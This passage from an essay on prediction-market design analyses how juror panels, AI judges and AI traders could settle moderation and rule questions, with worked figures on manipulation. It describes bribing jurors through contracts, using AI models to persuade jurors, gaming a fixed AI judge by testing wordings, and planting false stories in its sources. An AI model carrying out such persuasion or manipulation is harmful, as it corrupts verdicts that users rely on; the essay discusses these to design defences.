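A commenter doubts that extraction would be so cheap. He trades the token of the Kleros cooperative and recalls a man who asked the cooperative to hire him at an inflated wage. The direct cost might have been 1 or 2 percent of the token's value, but the commenter would have sold at a 5 to 10 percent discount if the proposal had passed, because that would have shown that the cooperative approved such requests. The post's author replies that this protection depends partly on the selection bias that organisations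 should want to remove, and that many holders would still not sell.

Citizens on a panel hold no token, so the consultant's exact attack doesn't carry over to value judgments, but vague rules and threats do. A rule's author could leave "serious insult" undefined until after the platform adopts it, or the operator of the best model could threaten to leave if the platform rejected his preferred rule.

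### Why a verdict is cheaper to move than a fact

To win a bet, a gossip site might sway a few jurors on a panel, but it could not change a country's GDP. The table assumes that nine jurors vote independently, and that each is equally likely to vote yes or no unless somebody has swayed her to vote yes.

| Jurors swayed | Chance that the majority votes yes | Expected share of yes votes |
|---|---|---|
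| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 56% |
| 2 | 77% | 61% |
| 3 | 89% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 72% |

Informed traders can't undo this kind of manipulation. Once two jurors have changed their votes, 77 cents is the correct price for a majority contract, and traders who know about the change will push the price there. A contract that pays according to the share of yes votes is less sensitive, because the same two jurors move its value by only 11 cents.

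A secret ballot normally makes bribery difficult because the buyer can't check how a juror voted. A prediction market site can bribe a juror without seeing her ballot by giving her 100 contracts that each pay a dollar if the majority votes yes. The other eight jurors split evenly 27 percent of the time, so voting yes earns her $27 more on average than voting no.

Persuading jurors may be cheaper still, and it needn't break any rule. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study didn't test jurors, but a company that knew who was on a panel could have a model talk to each member about the case. The platform can make this harder by drawing jurors late, keeping their names secret and giving them all the same material.

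If jurors can see the price, the site has another way to manipulate the verdict. In an earlier example, learning that a rule's price had been above 50 cents raised its chance of acceptance from 40 to 70 percent. Suppose the site buys enough contracts to raise the price from 40 cents to 70. On average, it loses about $19 if jurors can't see the price but gains about $18 if they can, because seeing the higher price makes them more likely to accept the rule.

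### Jurors who also trade

*Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) proposes a design for markets where jurors may already hold bets on the outcome they decide, and nobody can tell which trades are theirs. Each contract pays a dollar multiplied by the share of jurors who vote yes, so with m jurors, one vote changes the payout by 1/m of a dollar. The organiser also pairs each juror with another at random and pays both only if their votes match.

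The size of this payment depends on how much one juror's opinion reveals about another's. Let μ₁ be the chance that a second juror privately thinks yes when the first does, and μ₀ the chance when the first thinks no. Their difference is δ, and their midpoint is c. Two matching yes votes earn each juror k(1 − c), and two matching no votes earn each of them kc, where the organiser chooses k. If the others vote honestly, a false vote costs a juror kδ/2 on average. A juror with n contracts can gain n/m from a false vote, so honesty is her best strategy as long as

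k ≥ 2n / (mδ)

Suppose one of nine jurors holds 138.63 contracts, the number it takes to move an LMSR price from 50 to 80 cents. A false vote would raise the value of her contracts by $15.40. In the Deep Funding pilot, two jurors disagreed 40 percent of the time. If yes and no are equally likely, then μ₁ is 0.6, μ₀ is 0.4 and δ is 0.2, so k has to be at least $154. At that minimum, a juror gets $77 for a matching vote, so she receives $46.20 on average if she votes honestly and $30.80 if she doesn't. The $15.40 difference equals what she would gain on her contracts by lying.

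Paying all nine jurors this way costs about $416 on average, six times the platform's maximum loss on the market itself. The payments would come to only $139 if the question were so clear that honest jurors always agreed, so keeping jurors honest costs more on contested questions of value.

Freeman and colleagues suggest paying for this with a trading fee. They calculate that a fee of under 5 percent can be enough on clear questions, even if one juror accounts for 2 percent of all the money at risk. When δ is 0.3, a fee of about 5 percent covers a juror who accounts for half a percent of the money. They also recommend assigning jurors only after the market closes, so that nobody can buy contracts knowing they will judge the outcome.

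The guarantee has two gaps. First, if every juror expects the others to vote yes, each earns the most by voting yes, whatever she thinks. Second, the payments protect against bets up to a certain size but not against bribes. In this example, a bribe over $15.40 would outweigh the penalty for a false vote.

### Disputed settlements and AI judges

a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, describes several disputes over how contracts on matters of fact should pay out:

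- Traders had put more than $6 million into contracts on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Maduro the winner and the opposition alleged fraud, so official information and credible reporting pointed to different payouts.
- A contract on territory in Ukraine depended on a particular online map, which somebody allegedly edited to change the result.
- Traders who correctly predicted that a US government shutdown would end on November 12 lost because the website named in the contract wasn't updated until the 13th.
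- A market on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit attracted over $200 million. It first settled as yes, but holders of the token UMA, who vote on disputed outcomes, reversed it. Large holders can vote on contracts they have bet on.

Hall proposes letting a language model settle such contracts. Before trading starts, the market's creator would record the exact model, its instructions and its permitted sources on a blockchain, where anyone could inspect them and nobody could change them. The model would have no bets of its own. Hall accepts that it would make mistakes, but argues that traders could allow for predictable ones. He also warns that somebody could plant false stories in its sources or, with much more effort, corrupt its training data.

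For a question of value, replacing the panel with an AI judge would defeat the purpose, because traders would be predicting a model's verdict and the platform would have no human verdict to appeal to. A fixed public model is also easy to manipulate, since someone drafting a rule can test a thousand wordings on it and submit the one it rates highest. An AI judge is better suited to factual checks around a panel, such as whether the jurors received the complete file and whether the vote count is correct.

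### Pushing the number that settles the bet

Since February 2026, Polymarket has offered contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin will be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at its start. A trader who holds such a contract can buy or sell Bitcoin just before the window closes to try to move the price in their favor. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50 percent in the last ten seconds of the window. Some of the resulting price movement reversed within ten seconds, as one would expect if traders were pushing the price instead of reacting to news.

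In the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, a side with a 90 to 100 percent chance of winning just before the close lost 34 percent of the time when the late trades went against it. In normal windows, such a side lost 1 percent of the time. Dai and colleagues identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators because of their profits in these unusual windows. These accounts made $8.2 million in two months, while small traders lost $7.6 million. Profits alone don't prove intent, but the same accounts broke even in other windows.

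Rhode and Strumpf were reassured by how quickly prices recovered after an attack, but a recovery after settlement doesn't help the losing side. In August, Polymarket started using an average price, soon taken over the last 60 seconds, so that a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. In the affected windows, 921 suspected accounts made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

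A majority verdict has a similar weakness, since a single vote can change the payout from nothing to a dollar. The platform can reduce this effect by paying in proportion to the share of yes votes and pooling several panels. With 27 jurors instead of nine, swaying two undecided jurors would move the payout by less than 4 cents.

### What it would cost the gossip site

The site pays about $91.60 for the contracts that move A's price from 50 to 80 cents when b is $100. The table shows the site's average result if the panel votes on the text of both rules, so that its bets stand either way.

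| | Buying contracts only | Buying contracts and swaying two of nine jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the panel accepts A | 50% | 77% |
| Cost of the contracts | $91.60 | $91.60 |
| Average payout | $69.30 | $107.20 |
| Average profit or loss, before any bribes | −$22.30 | +$15.60 |

An expected loss of $22.30 won't deter a site that stands to gain $10,000. To raise the expected loss to $10,000, the platform would have to increase b to about $44,800 and risk losing up to $31,000 of its own money on the market. Other traders can also make it more expensive to push up A's price by selling A back down, but they would have to do so about 450 times before the site's expected losses reached $10,000. An expected loss of $22.30 is enough to deter an operator who has only $10 to gain from a single moderation case, provided the platform multiplies payments on the 5 percent of cases it reviews.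 If it refunds trades on the other cases without multiplying those payments, the expected loss falls to $1.12.

Swaying two jurors improves the result of the site's bets by $37.90, so it would be worth up to about $19 per juror even if no other trader corrected the price. If others do correct it, swaying the jurors is worth far more to the site. Traders who sell A back down to 50 cents now lose money on average, and those who find out about the jurors will value A at 77 cents, more than B. The site could then get its rule adopted without buying any contracts.

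The site's task is harder if it can't find out who will serve. To get two friendly jurors on the panel on average, it then has to sway about two-ninths of the pool. That is four or five people in a pool of 20, which is roughly how many people had completed the whole process in Deep Funding's jury app after three months. It is 2.2 million people on a platform that draws its jurors from ten million users.

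## Markets with few traders

Much of the defence against the gossip site depends on other traders selling rule A to bring its price back down, but few people may trade on questions of value. An election gives millions of people one question to bet on, whereas the platform has 1,000 moderation cases, and few people besides the author and the mayor care what happens to the parasite post. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a progress report on Deep Funding's second round, describes about $1,500 in trades so far on markets covering 98 projects and their dependencies, or roughly $15 a project.

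### Why nobody takes the other side

Even people who care about a case may refuse to bet on it. Suppose everybody knows that model X has read the case file, and that its estimate is equally likely to be 80 or 40 percent. Y hasn't read the file, so it values the contract at 60 cents. If Y offers to buy at 55 cents, X will sell only when its estimate is 40 percent, so Y loses an average of 15 cents on every contract it buys. Y can protect itself by offering no more than 40 cents, but then X has nothing to gain by selling.

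Economists have proved general versions of this, known as no-trade theorems. If traders start from the same beliefs, bet only to make money, and know this about one another, then one trader's willingness to accept a bet gives the other a reason not to offer it.

Large markets avoid the problem because many people bet for other reasons. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups users of Kalshi's election markets by how often they traded. Users who traded only once, perhaps to back a favourite candidate, lost 56 percent of the money they traded. The 0.2 percent of users who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79 percent of the dollar volume and made 1.5 percent. The casual bettors' losses help pay for the experts' research. But few people will bet on a moderation appeal out of loyalty to one side.

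A subsidy can replace those losses. The LMSR's market maker has no information of its own about the case and trades with anyone, and the platform accepts that the market maker will usually lose money. Y no longer has to wonder why somebody wants to sell, although the current price may still reflect what X knows. Klingert and Meyer (2018), in *Comparing Prediction Market Mechanisms*, quote a software provider who had run markets with and without Hanson's market maker and saw at least ten times as many trades with it. Busy markets can do without such a market maker, and according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), prediction markets such as Polymarket went back to matching buyers with sellers once they had enough volume.

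### Choosing the liquidity parameter

The platform still has to decide how large b should be. If a trader spends m dollars on yes shares in an LMSR market, the price moves from p to p′, where

1 − p′ = (1 − p) e^(−m/b)

The table applies this to a market that opens at 50 cents. In one case, someone spends $20 on a hunch. In the other, the traders know the true chance is 80 percent but have only $50 between them.

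| b | Platform's maximum loss | Price after the $20 hunch | Price after the informed trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $7 | 93 cents | 80 cents |
| $100 | $69 | 59 cents | 70 cents |
| $1,000 | $693 | 51 cents | 52 cents |

If b is $10, one careless trade moves the price from 50% to near certainty, and a thin market may have no one to correct it. If b is $1,000, informed traders barely move the price, so the platform would be acting on its own opening price while telling users that the price came from a market.

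Giving traders more money doesn't fully solve this, because cautious traders won't spend it. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, models traders who dislike risk. In this model, the LMSR's market maker affects the final price like an extra trader with weight b who always believes the opening price is right. For example, if three traders with a weight of 50 each all estimate 80 percent, and b is 100, the price settles at 70 cents however long they trade. With ten such traders, it settles at 76 cents.

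A smaller b reduces this bias, but the price then takes more trades to settle because each trader moves it further towards her own estimate. A market with few traders also has few trades, so no choice of b makes it accurate. Karimi and Dimitrov still offer a method for choosing b in *On the Road to Making Science of “Art”*. The organiser estimates how cautious the traders might be, sets a limit on how far their reports may differ from their beliefs, and picks the largest b that stays within that limit.

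Deep Funding's operators ran into the same trade-off with a different automated market maker. Their trial run used about $44,000 of liquidity and got about $38,000 back, and they regard the $6,000 loss as the cost of the information. They say the amount of liquidity has an "undue influence" on projects' final weights. Prices don't move when there is too much liquidity and swing wildly when there is too little.

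This influence affects real grants. In the second round, which divides $350,000, an AI model's estimates set the opening weights. Suppose a project opens at 3 percent and every trader thinks it deserves 4. By the traders' estimate it should receive $14,000. But if the operators have put so much money into the market that the traders can barely move the price, the project gets close to $10,500, even though no trader agrees with the AI model's estimate.

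The operators are interested in a liquidity-sensitive version of the LMSR, which Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010) introduced. The ordinary LMSR looks only at the difference between the two sides. As Li and Vaughan, in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers*, point out, it charges the next buyer the same whether traders hold 100 shares of one outcome and none of the other, or 10,100 and 10,000. The liquidity-sensitive version instead sets

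b = α × (total shares outstanding)

where α is a small constant, so prices move less as trading grows. With α at 0.05, a $20 purchase moves the price of a yes share from 53 to 92 cents when traders hold 100 shares on each side. When they hold 10,000 on each side, it moves the price by less than a cent.

In return, the prices of yes and no add up to more than a dollar. In this example, each starts at about 53.5 cents, so a trader whose estimate is between 46.5 and 53.5 percent has no reason to buy either. Li and Vaughan show that every market maker in their adaptive class loses some information this way.

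The variant would suit a platform whose organiser can't predict which of its 1,000 cases will attract traders. But it doesn't help with cases that attract few, since b stays small and the price stays unstable. The organiser also has to choose α and the starting number of shares, so the final weights would still depend partly on those choices.

### An experiment with groups of three

With so few traders, a market may not be the best way to combine what they know. Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, tested four methods on groups of three students at Caltech:

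- Double auction: the students posted offers and traded with one another.
- Pari-mutuel betting: they bought tickets, and the holders of winning tickets shared the pool, as at a racetrack.
- Market scoring rule: they took turns changing a public forecast under Hanson's logarithmic rule.
- Repeated poll: each student announced probabilities and saw the group's average, five times over. All three then received the same payment, which depended on the score of the final average.

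In the simple version, the experimenters secretly picked one of two biased coins, showed each student a few flips of it and asked for the chance of heads. The complex version used three coins in an unknown order, two of them linked, which gave eight possible results. The table shows the average distance between each group's forecast and the forecast that its members' combined information implied.

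| Method | Two outcomes | Eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Pari-mutuel betting | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

The double auction did well with two outcomes and worst with eight. Three people couldn't watch eight contracts at once, and they missed errors they could have spotted without any private information. In the pari-mutuel version, nobody bet in 9 of the 32 complex rounds.

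Averaging seems to have helped the poll. Under the scoring rule, the last trader's estimate becomes the group's forecast, however bad it is. In the complex rounds of the poll, the last individual report was worse than average 21 times, but the group's forecast only 8 times. Students in the poll also had no reason to mislead each other, because they would all earn the same amount. The researchers counted 3 students who seemed to bluff in the poll and 14 in the double auction.

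With eight outcomes, the poll's lead over the scoring rule could be due to chance, because there were only four groups per method in each version. Even the poll usually did worse than the odds anyone could have calculated from the coins while ignoring the flips. Klingert and Meyer note that the scoring rule's poor result with two outcomes conflicts with another experiment. In their own simulations, the LMSR produced more trades and steadier prices than a double auction, but which of the two was more accurate depended on the setting and the traders.

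The number of yes votes on a panel of nine has ten possible outcomes, so the complex version is the closer comparison for a platform that wants that number, and it counts against a double auction. The poll's drawback for AI traders, however, is that everybody earns the same, so an operator can enter a model that just repeats the average. The platform could keep a private record of which models did best, but if it used that record to choose a model for the unreviewed cases, the models would again have a reason to mislead one another.

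### Why the highest price is usually too high

Noise inflates the winner's price more when the platform chooses among many options. Suppose it opens markets on 16 drafts of a rule, and the panel has a 60 percent chance of accepting each one. The prices have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 16 such errors averages 1.77 standard deviations above zero, so the winning draft trades at about 78 cents on average, 18 points too high even without manipulation. The winner would be overpriced by 6 points with two drafts and by 25 with 100.

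If a market has plenty of informed traders, they can profit by selling whatever is overpriced. In a thin market the platform has to make the correction itself, by moving each price towards the average of all of them:

corrected price = average + (price − average) × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the drafts' true chances and E is the variance of the pricing errors. If the drafts are equally good, V is zero and every corrected price is 60 cents. If their true chances have a standard deviation of 10 points, as the pricing errors do, the winner trades at about 85 cents on average and its corrected price is between 72 and 73 cents.

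The platform could estimate E by running some questions in two separate markets with different traders and taking half the average squared difference between the paired prices. Subtracting this estimate from the variance of prices across the drafts gives an estimate of V.

When all the markets are equally noisy, the correction doesn't change which draft wins, but it still matters if the platform adopts a draft only above some threshold or tells users how likely the panel is to approve it. When some markets are noisier than others, the correction can also change which draft wins. Suppose the average price is 60 cents and the true chances of approval have a standard deviation of 10 points. Draft A trades at 70 cents in a busy market with a typical error of 5 points, and draft B trades at 75 cents in a thin market with a typical error of 20 points. The corrected prices are 68 cents for A and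 63 cents for B, so the platform should choose A.

A simpler method is to let one group of traders pick the winner and use a second group's price to estimate the winner's chances. This works only if the groups make unrelated errors. Two groups of AI models with similar training would probably overrate the same draft, and comparing their prices would also make E look too small.

### What cheap AI traders add

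Vitalik Buterin's hope that AI models will trade in millions of tiny markets is plausible on cost. X's expected profit from moving the price of the parasite post from 50 to 80 cents was about $19 with b at $100, and would be 19 cents with b at $1. That would still cover the operator's costs if reading the file and trading cost 5 cents. Lowering b to $1 cuts the most the platform could lose on 1,000 cases from about $69,000 to $693. X can also trade on all 1,000 cases the same day and return if new facts emerge.

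A second model has much less to gain. If Y estimates 82 percent and the price is already 80 cents, its expected profit is 13 cents with b at $100, but only about a tenth of a cent with b at $1. Y's operator won't spend 5 cents to make a tenth of a cent. A market open to any number of similar models can therefore end up with one trader, and with nobody watching for the gossip site, which could spend 92 cents to move the price from 50 to 80 cents. If somebody has a model with good reason to estimate 60 percent, its expected profit from correcting X is 10 cents, even with b at $1.

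Adding copies of the same model to a market doesn't make it more accurate. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which copies of a small Llama model traded in an LMSR market on factual questions that people often get wrong. One copy answered 70.2 percent correctly, while markets of 5 to 40 copies scored between 66 and 69.6 percent. By the usual formula for correlated errors, each market had about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing Llama with a second model family raised this to a little over two.

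Much of the similarity came from training on human preferences, which teaches a model to give answers people like. In one pair of models, this training raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.56 to 0.80. These were small, overconfident models, and nobody has run the same test on panel verdicts. But if the effect carries over, preference training would make models worse at correcting one another.

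AI traders do better when each has information that the others lack. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran 1,772 LMSR markets with three AI traders each and gave every trader part of the answer. In the easiest of three versions, each trader knew one of three yes-or-no facts, and the contract paid out if at least two were yes. A first trader whose fact is yes should move the price to 75 cents. The second can infer that fact from the price and, if her own is also yes, move the price to a dollar. The median market's probability for the correct outcome was nearly 100 percent in the two easier versions and 73 percent in the hardest.

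In the hardest version, each trader knew two of the three facts, and the contract paid out if exactly two were yes. All three were yes, so the first two traders should have left the price at 50 cents, and the third had to infer the answer from the unchanged price. The median market gave the correct outcome a probability of only 50 percent. Frontier models from spring 2026 did better on the three easier versions. They failed about as often on the hardest, though their markets ended near 50 cents instead of at a price that strongly favored the wrong outcome.

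All the models on the moderation platform read the same file, but the platform could also invite operators with their own data, such as interviews with users or records of local disputes.

Evidence from real markets suggests that AI traders won't seek out thin markets on their own. *Prediction Arena* (2026) describes AI agents that can search all of Polymarket for trades, but their search tools filter out markets with too little liquidity or volume. AI agents that trade often aren't necessarily well informed, either. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), which replays past markets, an agent running on the small model GPT-4.1 nano lost more money than one that traded at random, mainly because it traded more. Such an agent could still help a thin market, the way casual bettors help markets on Kalshi, because its losses would give better-informed traders a reason to take part.

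Before paying for a market on every case, the platform could check whether the market price predicts panel verdicts better than the best single model does. If it doesn't, the platform could pay that model by an ordinary scoring rule and spend the rest of the subsidy on more verdicts.

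## Delay, and settling bets before a verdict or without one

More verdicts would give the platform a better record of its traders, but the traders would still have to wait for them. The panel rules on moderation cases after six months and on a new rule after a year. Some judgments take far longer. Hanson, for example, would wait thirty years before asking historians to rank scientific papers. Traders can't use the money they have staked until the verdict, which makes prices less accurate.

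### What waiting costs

Suppose money earns 5 percent a year elsewhere, the verdict is two years away, and everybody agrees that a contract has a 97 percent chance of paying a dollar. A trader who buys at 90 cents expects a return of 3.8 percent a year, so she does better by leaving her money where it is. She would buy only below 88 cents, which is 97 cents divided by 1.05². A trader betting against the contract would expect to beat 5 percent only if the price were above 97.3 cents. The price can therefore stay at 90 cents for a while, because nobody expects to gain by correcting it.

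In general, let q be the true chance and D the value today of a dollar paid at settlement. Nobody gains by trading while the price is between qD and 1 − (1 − q)D. The table applies this to the two-year wait, where D is 0.907.

| True chance | Lowest price nobody corrects | Highest price nobody corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.7 cents | 12.0 cents |
| 50% | 45.4 cents | 54.6 cents |
| 97% | 88.0 cents | 97.3 cents |

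Long waits therefore allow likely outcomes to be priced too low and unlikely ones too high. The price range is always 1 − D wide, which is 9.3 cents for a two-year wait, 4.8 cents for one year and 2.4 cents for six months. If the panel, ruling after a year, had a 70 percent chance of accepting rule A and a 72 percent chance of accepting rule B, A could trade at 71 cents and B at 69, and the platform would adopt the worse rule.

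A trader can avoid the wait by selling early, but only if other traders soon correct the price, which may never happen in a thin market. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, cite Antweiler's related observation that traders lose interest in a market that lasts for years.

Real prices fit this pattern. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, examined over 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets and found that prices were fairly well calibrated shortly before settlement. For distant events, prices were too low on likely outcomes and too high on unlikely ones. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, found the same bias on Kalshi, where prices also became more accurate closer to closing. Delay is probably not the only cause. More news is available near the end of a market, and Bürgi and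 colleagues partly attribute the bias to traders who overestimate their chances of winning.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) estimates the discount factor D from contracts whose outcome is nearly certain, then tests whether dividing other prices by D makes long-dated forecasts more reliable. A platform could try the same correction, but it doesn't work for both sides of a bet at once. If D is 0.907, a yes price of 90 cents becomes 99 percent and a no price of 10 cents becomes 11 percent, so the two probabilities add up to 110 percent.

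### Freeing the traders' money

The simplest remedy is to pay interest on stakes. Kalshi advertises a variable 3.5 percent a year on cash and open positions. Polymarket has offered 4 percent on positions in selected markets, "to keep long-term pricing accurate". If money earns 5 percent elsewhere, Kalshi's rate shrinks the two-year range from 9.3 cents to about 3 cents, and Polymarket's shrinks it to about 2 cents.

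A loan secured on the contract would also free a trader's money. But the lender takes a large risk unless the contract is nearly certain to pay, so loans help least with contested questions.

Sampling a few cases and scaling up the payments can help or hurt, depending on when the platform draws the sample. To move the price of the parasite post from 50 to 80 cents, X risks losing $91.63, or $1,833 if the platform multiplies payments by 20. If the platform holds that stake for six months on every case, X gives up about $45 of interest for an expected profit of $19. But if the platform draws the 50 cases as soon as trading closes and returns the stakes on the other 950 that day, X gives up $2.26 a case on average.

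A contest can avoid stakes by using the quadratic rule, which pays between zero and a dollar and so requires no deposit from a model's operator. Waiting makes the payment less valuable, which weakens the incentive to do research but doesn't change which report is best.

None of this helps if the event that settles the bet also prevents payment. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that asks forecasters how likely it is to go bankrupt and will pay them next quarter. They should report zero, because they will be paid only if the firm survives. The platform would have the same problem with a rule that might put it out of business.

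### Today's opinion or tomorrow's

A delayed verdict rewards traders for predicting what opinion will be when the verdict is given. Suppose 60 percent of the public would restore the parasite post today, but traders correctly expect support to fall to 45 percent by the time the panel meets. They will price the contract at 38 cents instead of 73, and the platform will delete a post that most people today would keep.

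Whether this is a fault depends on why opinion changes. If citizens learn in the meantime which insults lead to harassment, their later verdict is better informed, and the platform benefits from anticipating it. Hanson has much the same reason for wanting to ask historians. But if opinion shifts because of an advertising campaign, or because users who disliked the platform's rules have left, today's users have no obvious reason to defer to the later verdict, yet traders earn just as much for predicting it.

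Uncertainty about whether support will rise or fall also affects the price. If support is equally likely to be 45 or 75 percent when the panel votes, average support is still 60 percent, but the contract is worth only 66 cents.

For cases that citizens can judge from a file, the platform could avoid the wait by holding the vote first. The panel would rule on 50 cases and seal the results, the models would trade on all 1,000, and the platform would open the results when trading closed. The price would then forecast opinion at a known date. But jurors would know during trading which cases were in the sample, and one of them might tell a trader. Voting first also can't shorten the wait for a verdict on a rule's first year in force, because that year has to pass before the panel can judge it.

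A developer may also replace X before the verdict arrives. The operator can still collect the winnings, so the incentive to forecast well remains. But X's record becomes less useful once nobody runs X, and its successor has no record. The platform could have the successor predict the old cases, but this would be a fair test only if its training data didn't include the verdicts. They could end up there, because authors who win appeals may well post about them.

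### Settling on a later trader's estimate

Traders wouldn't have to wait if the platform could settle their bets without a panel. It could pay everyone according to the closing price, but then traders would have to guess where others would push that price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams compare this to the economist John Maynard Keynes's description of the stock market as a beauty contest in which people try to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

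Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful version for questions whose answers nobody can check, or can check only at great expense. Content moderation is one of their examples. The market works as follows:

1. The organiser posts an opening estimate. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports, and replace the current estimate with their own.
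2. After each report, the organiser closes the market with a small fixed probability, say 2 percent.
3. The last trader's estimate, r, takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last k traders, including the very last, receive a flat fee.
5. Every earlier trader is scored against r. A trader who changed the estimate from q₀ to q receives

b[r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

If the market has a 2 percent chance of closing after each report, it lasts for 50 reports on average. If k is 10, it pays about 40 traders by score. Suppose X moves the estimate for the parasite post from 50 to 80 percent and the last trader reports 75 percent. With b at $100, X earns $12.34, the same amount it would have earned by buying LMSR contracts that each paid 75 cents.

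Honesty can be the best strategy because the last trader has seen everybody's reports and has some evidence of her own. X doesn't know what that evidence will be, but if X expected the evidence to raise the estimate on average, X should have raised its own estimate already. So X's best forecast of an honest last report is its own current belief.

However, the last trader relies partly on X's report. In one of Srinivasan and colleagues' examples, the estimate starts at 50 percent, and a trader's private clue puts the chance at either 49 or 99 percent. The only trader after her has almost no evidence and believes whatever she reports. If her clue puts the chance at 49 percent, then with b at $100 she earns about 2 cents by reporting 49 and about $64 by reporting 99.

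Paying the last k traders a flat fee removes this temptation, because at least k more clues then affect r after each scored trader has traded. If those clues are independent, they eventually outweigh a lie. If each clue is a yes or a no that is right two-thirds of the time, 50 later clues keep a liar's expected influence on r below 2 percentage points, by Srinivasan and colleagues' bound. If each clue is right 90 percent of the time, ten are enough.

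The random closing keeps traders from knowing whether they are among the last k. Traders who knew they were would have no reason to read the file, and the last trader would know that her report alone settled every bet.

Honesty is an equilibrium: it is each trader's best strategy if the others are honest. Another equilibrium is for everybody to repeat the opening estimate, but they would then earn nothing, which makes honesty more attractive. However, if the organiser pays each trader sooner by comparing her report with the one made, say, ten reports later, traders can alternate between reports of 0 and 100 percent and collect unlimited payments.

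The proof assumes that traders are rational, indifferent to risk and known to be so. They must also have a common prior, meaning that any two who had seen the same evidence would give the same estimate. Different clues must lead to different estimates, and no clue may be almost worthless or almost conclusive. The clues must also be independent once the true answer is fixed.

Brown and McCormick point out that traders must also be indifferent to the result and trade only once. An open online market may record only trades, not who made them, so the gossip site could make many trades in a row under different names, and the later reports would no longer contain independent evidence.

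Independence may be the hardest condition for AI traders to meet. Models tend to make the same errors, so adding more models that read the same file won't supply ten separate clues, let alone 50.

### When traders disagree about values

The assumption of a common prior is plausible when traders disagree because they have different information, but it fails when they have the same information and different values.

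Suppose the question is whether the parasite post *should* have stayed up, and every trader has read the whole file, so later traders are no better informed than earlier ones. Sixty percent of traders care most about free expression and put the probability at 80 percent. The other 40 percent care most about civility and put it at 30 percent. If everyone is honest, r is 80 percent when the last trader is from the larger group and 30 percent when she is from the smaller one, for an average of 60 percent.

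A trader earns the most by reporting the average she expects, so members of both camps should report 60 percent. With b at $100, reporting their real views instead would cost a supporter of free expression about $10 on average and a supporter of civility about $19. Once everyone stops reporting honestly, the last report is whatever traders expect it to be. Even the 60 percent depends mostly on how many traders from each camp took part, and it would be 50 percent if the camps' sizes were reversed.

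Brown and McCormick reach a similar conclusion without a formal proof. If two groups have different priors, neither can ignore the other, because the last trader may belong to either. Brown and McCormick suspect the market would become equivalent to a vote among token holders, and suggest settling it only if the last k estimates are close together.

The platform can reduce the problem by asking whether a panel of nine *would* restore the post. Both camps can agree that a panel probably would, even if one camp thinks that decision would be wrong. But the market then depends on a panel again, and if no panel ever meets, traders cannot find out that they share a mistaken idea of what citizens think.

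### Peer prediction and the truth serum

The self-resolving market is a form of peer prediction, in which an organiser pays people based on how their answers compare with one another's. Freeman and colleagues' proposal to pay jurors whose votes match uses the same idea.

Suppose the platform asks a large pool of jurors whether the parasite post should have stayed up. Jurors know that either 90 or 60 percent of the pool privately thinks yes, and that the two are equally likely. A juror's own opinion is evidence about which figure is correct. A juror who thinks yes expects 78 percent of the others to think yes, while one who thinks no expects 66 percent to.

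The most obvious scheme pays a dollar when two jurors' answers match. A juror who thinks the answer is no has a 34 percent chance of a match if she says no and 66 percent if she says yes, so she can expect to earn more by lying. Lehmann describes a similar problem in a game that rewarded two players for giving an image the same label. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

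Peer prediction turns each juror's answer into a forecast of another juror's answer. A yes counts as forecasting a 78 percent chance that the other juror says yes, and a no as forecasting a 66 percent chance. The platform scores the forecast by the quadratic rule. Answering honestly is then a juror's best strategy if the others do too, but the platform has to know those two percentages in advance.

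Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require that knowledge. Each juror gives her own answer and predicts the share of jurors who will say yes. Her answer earns

ln(actual share who gave that answer / average predicted share)

where the average is the geometric mean. An answer therefore pays well if it is more common than the jurors predicted. Someone who thinks no expects a larger share of noes than a typical juror does, so she expects her honest answer to be surprisingly common. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

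The table gives the average payment a juror expects for her answer, counting one point of the truth serum's score as a dollar.

| What happens | Paid for matching | Peer prediction | Truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks no and says no | 34 cents | 78 cents | +17 cents |
| She thinks no and says yes | 66 cents | 76 cents | −12 cents |
| She thinks yes and says yes | 78 cents | 83 cents | +2 cents |
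| She thinks yes and says no | 22 cents | 81 cents | −33 cents |
| Everyone says yes regardless | $1 | 95 cents | 0 |

The last row shows an uninformative equilibrium, in which jurors say yes only because they expect the others to, and the platform learns nothing. Under this form of peer prediction, jurors each earn 95 cents this way without having to read the file, compared with an average of 82 cents for answering honestly. Under the truth serum, if everybody says yes and predicts that everybody will, the answers earn nothing because yes is exactly as common as predicted.

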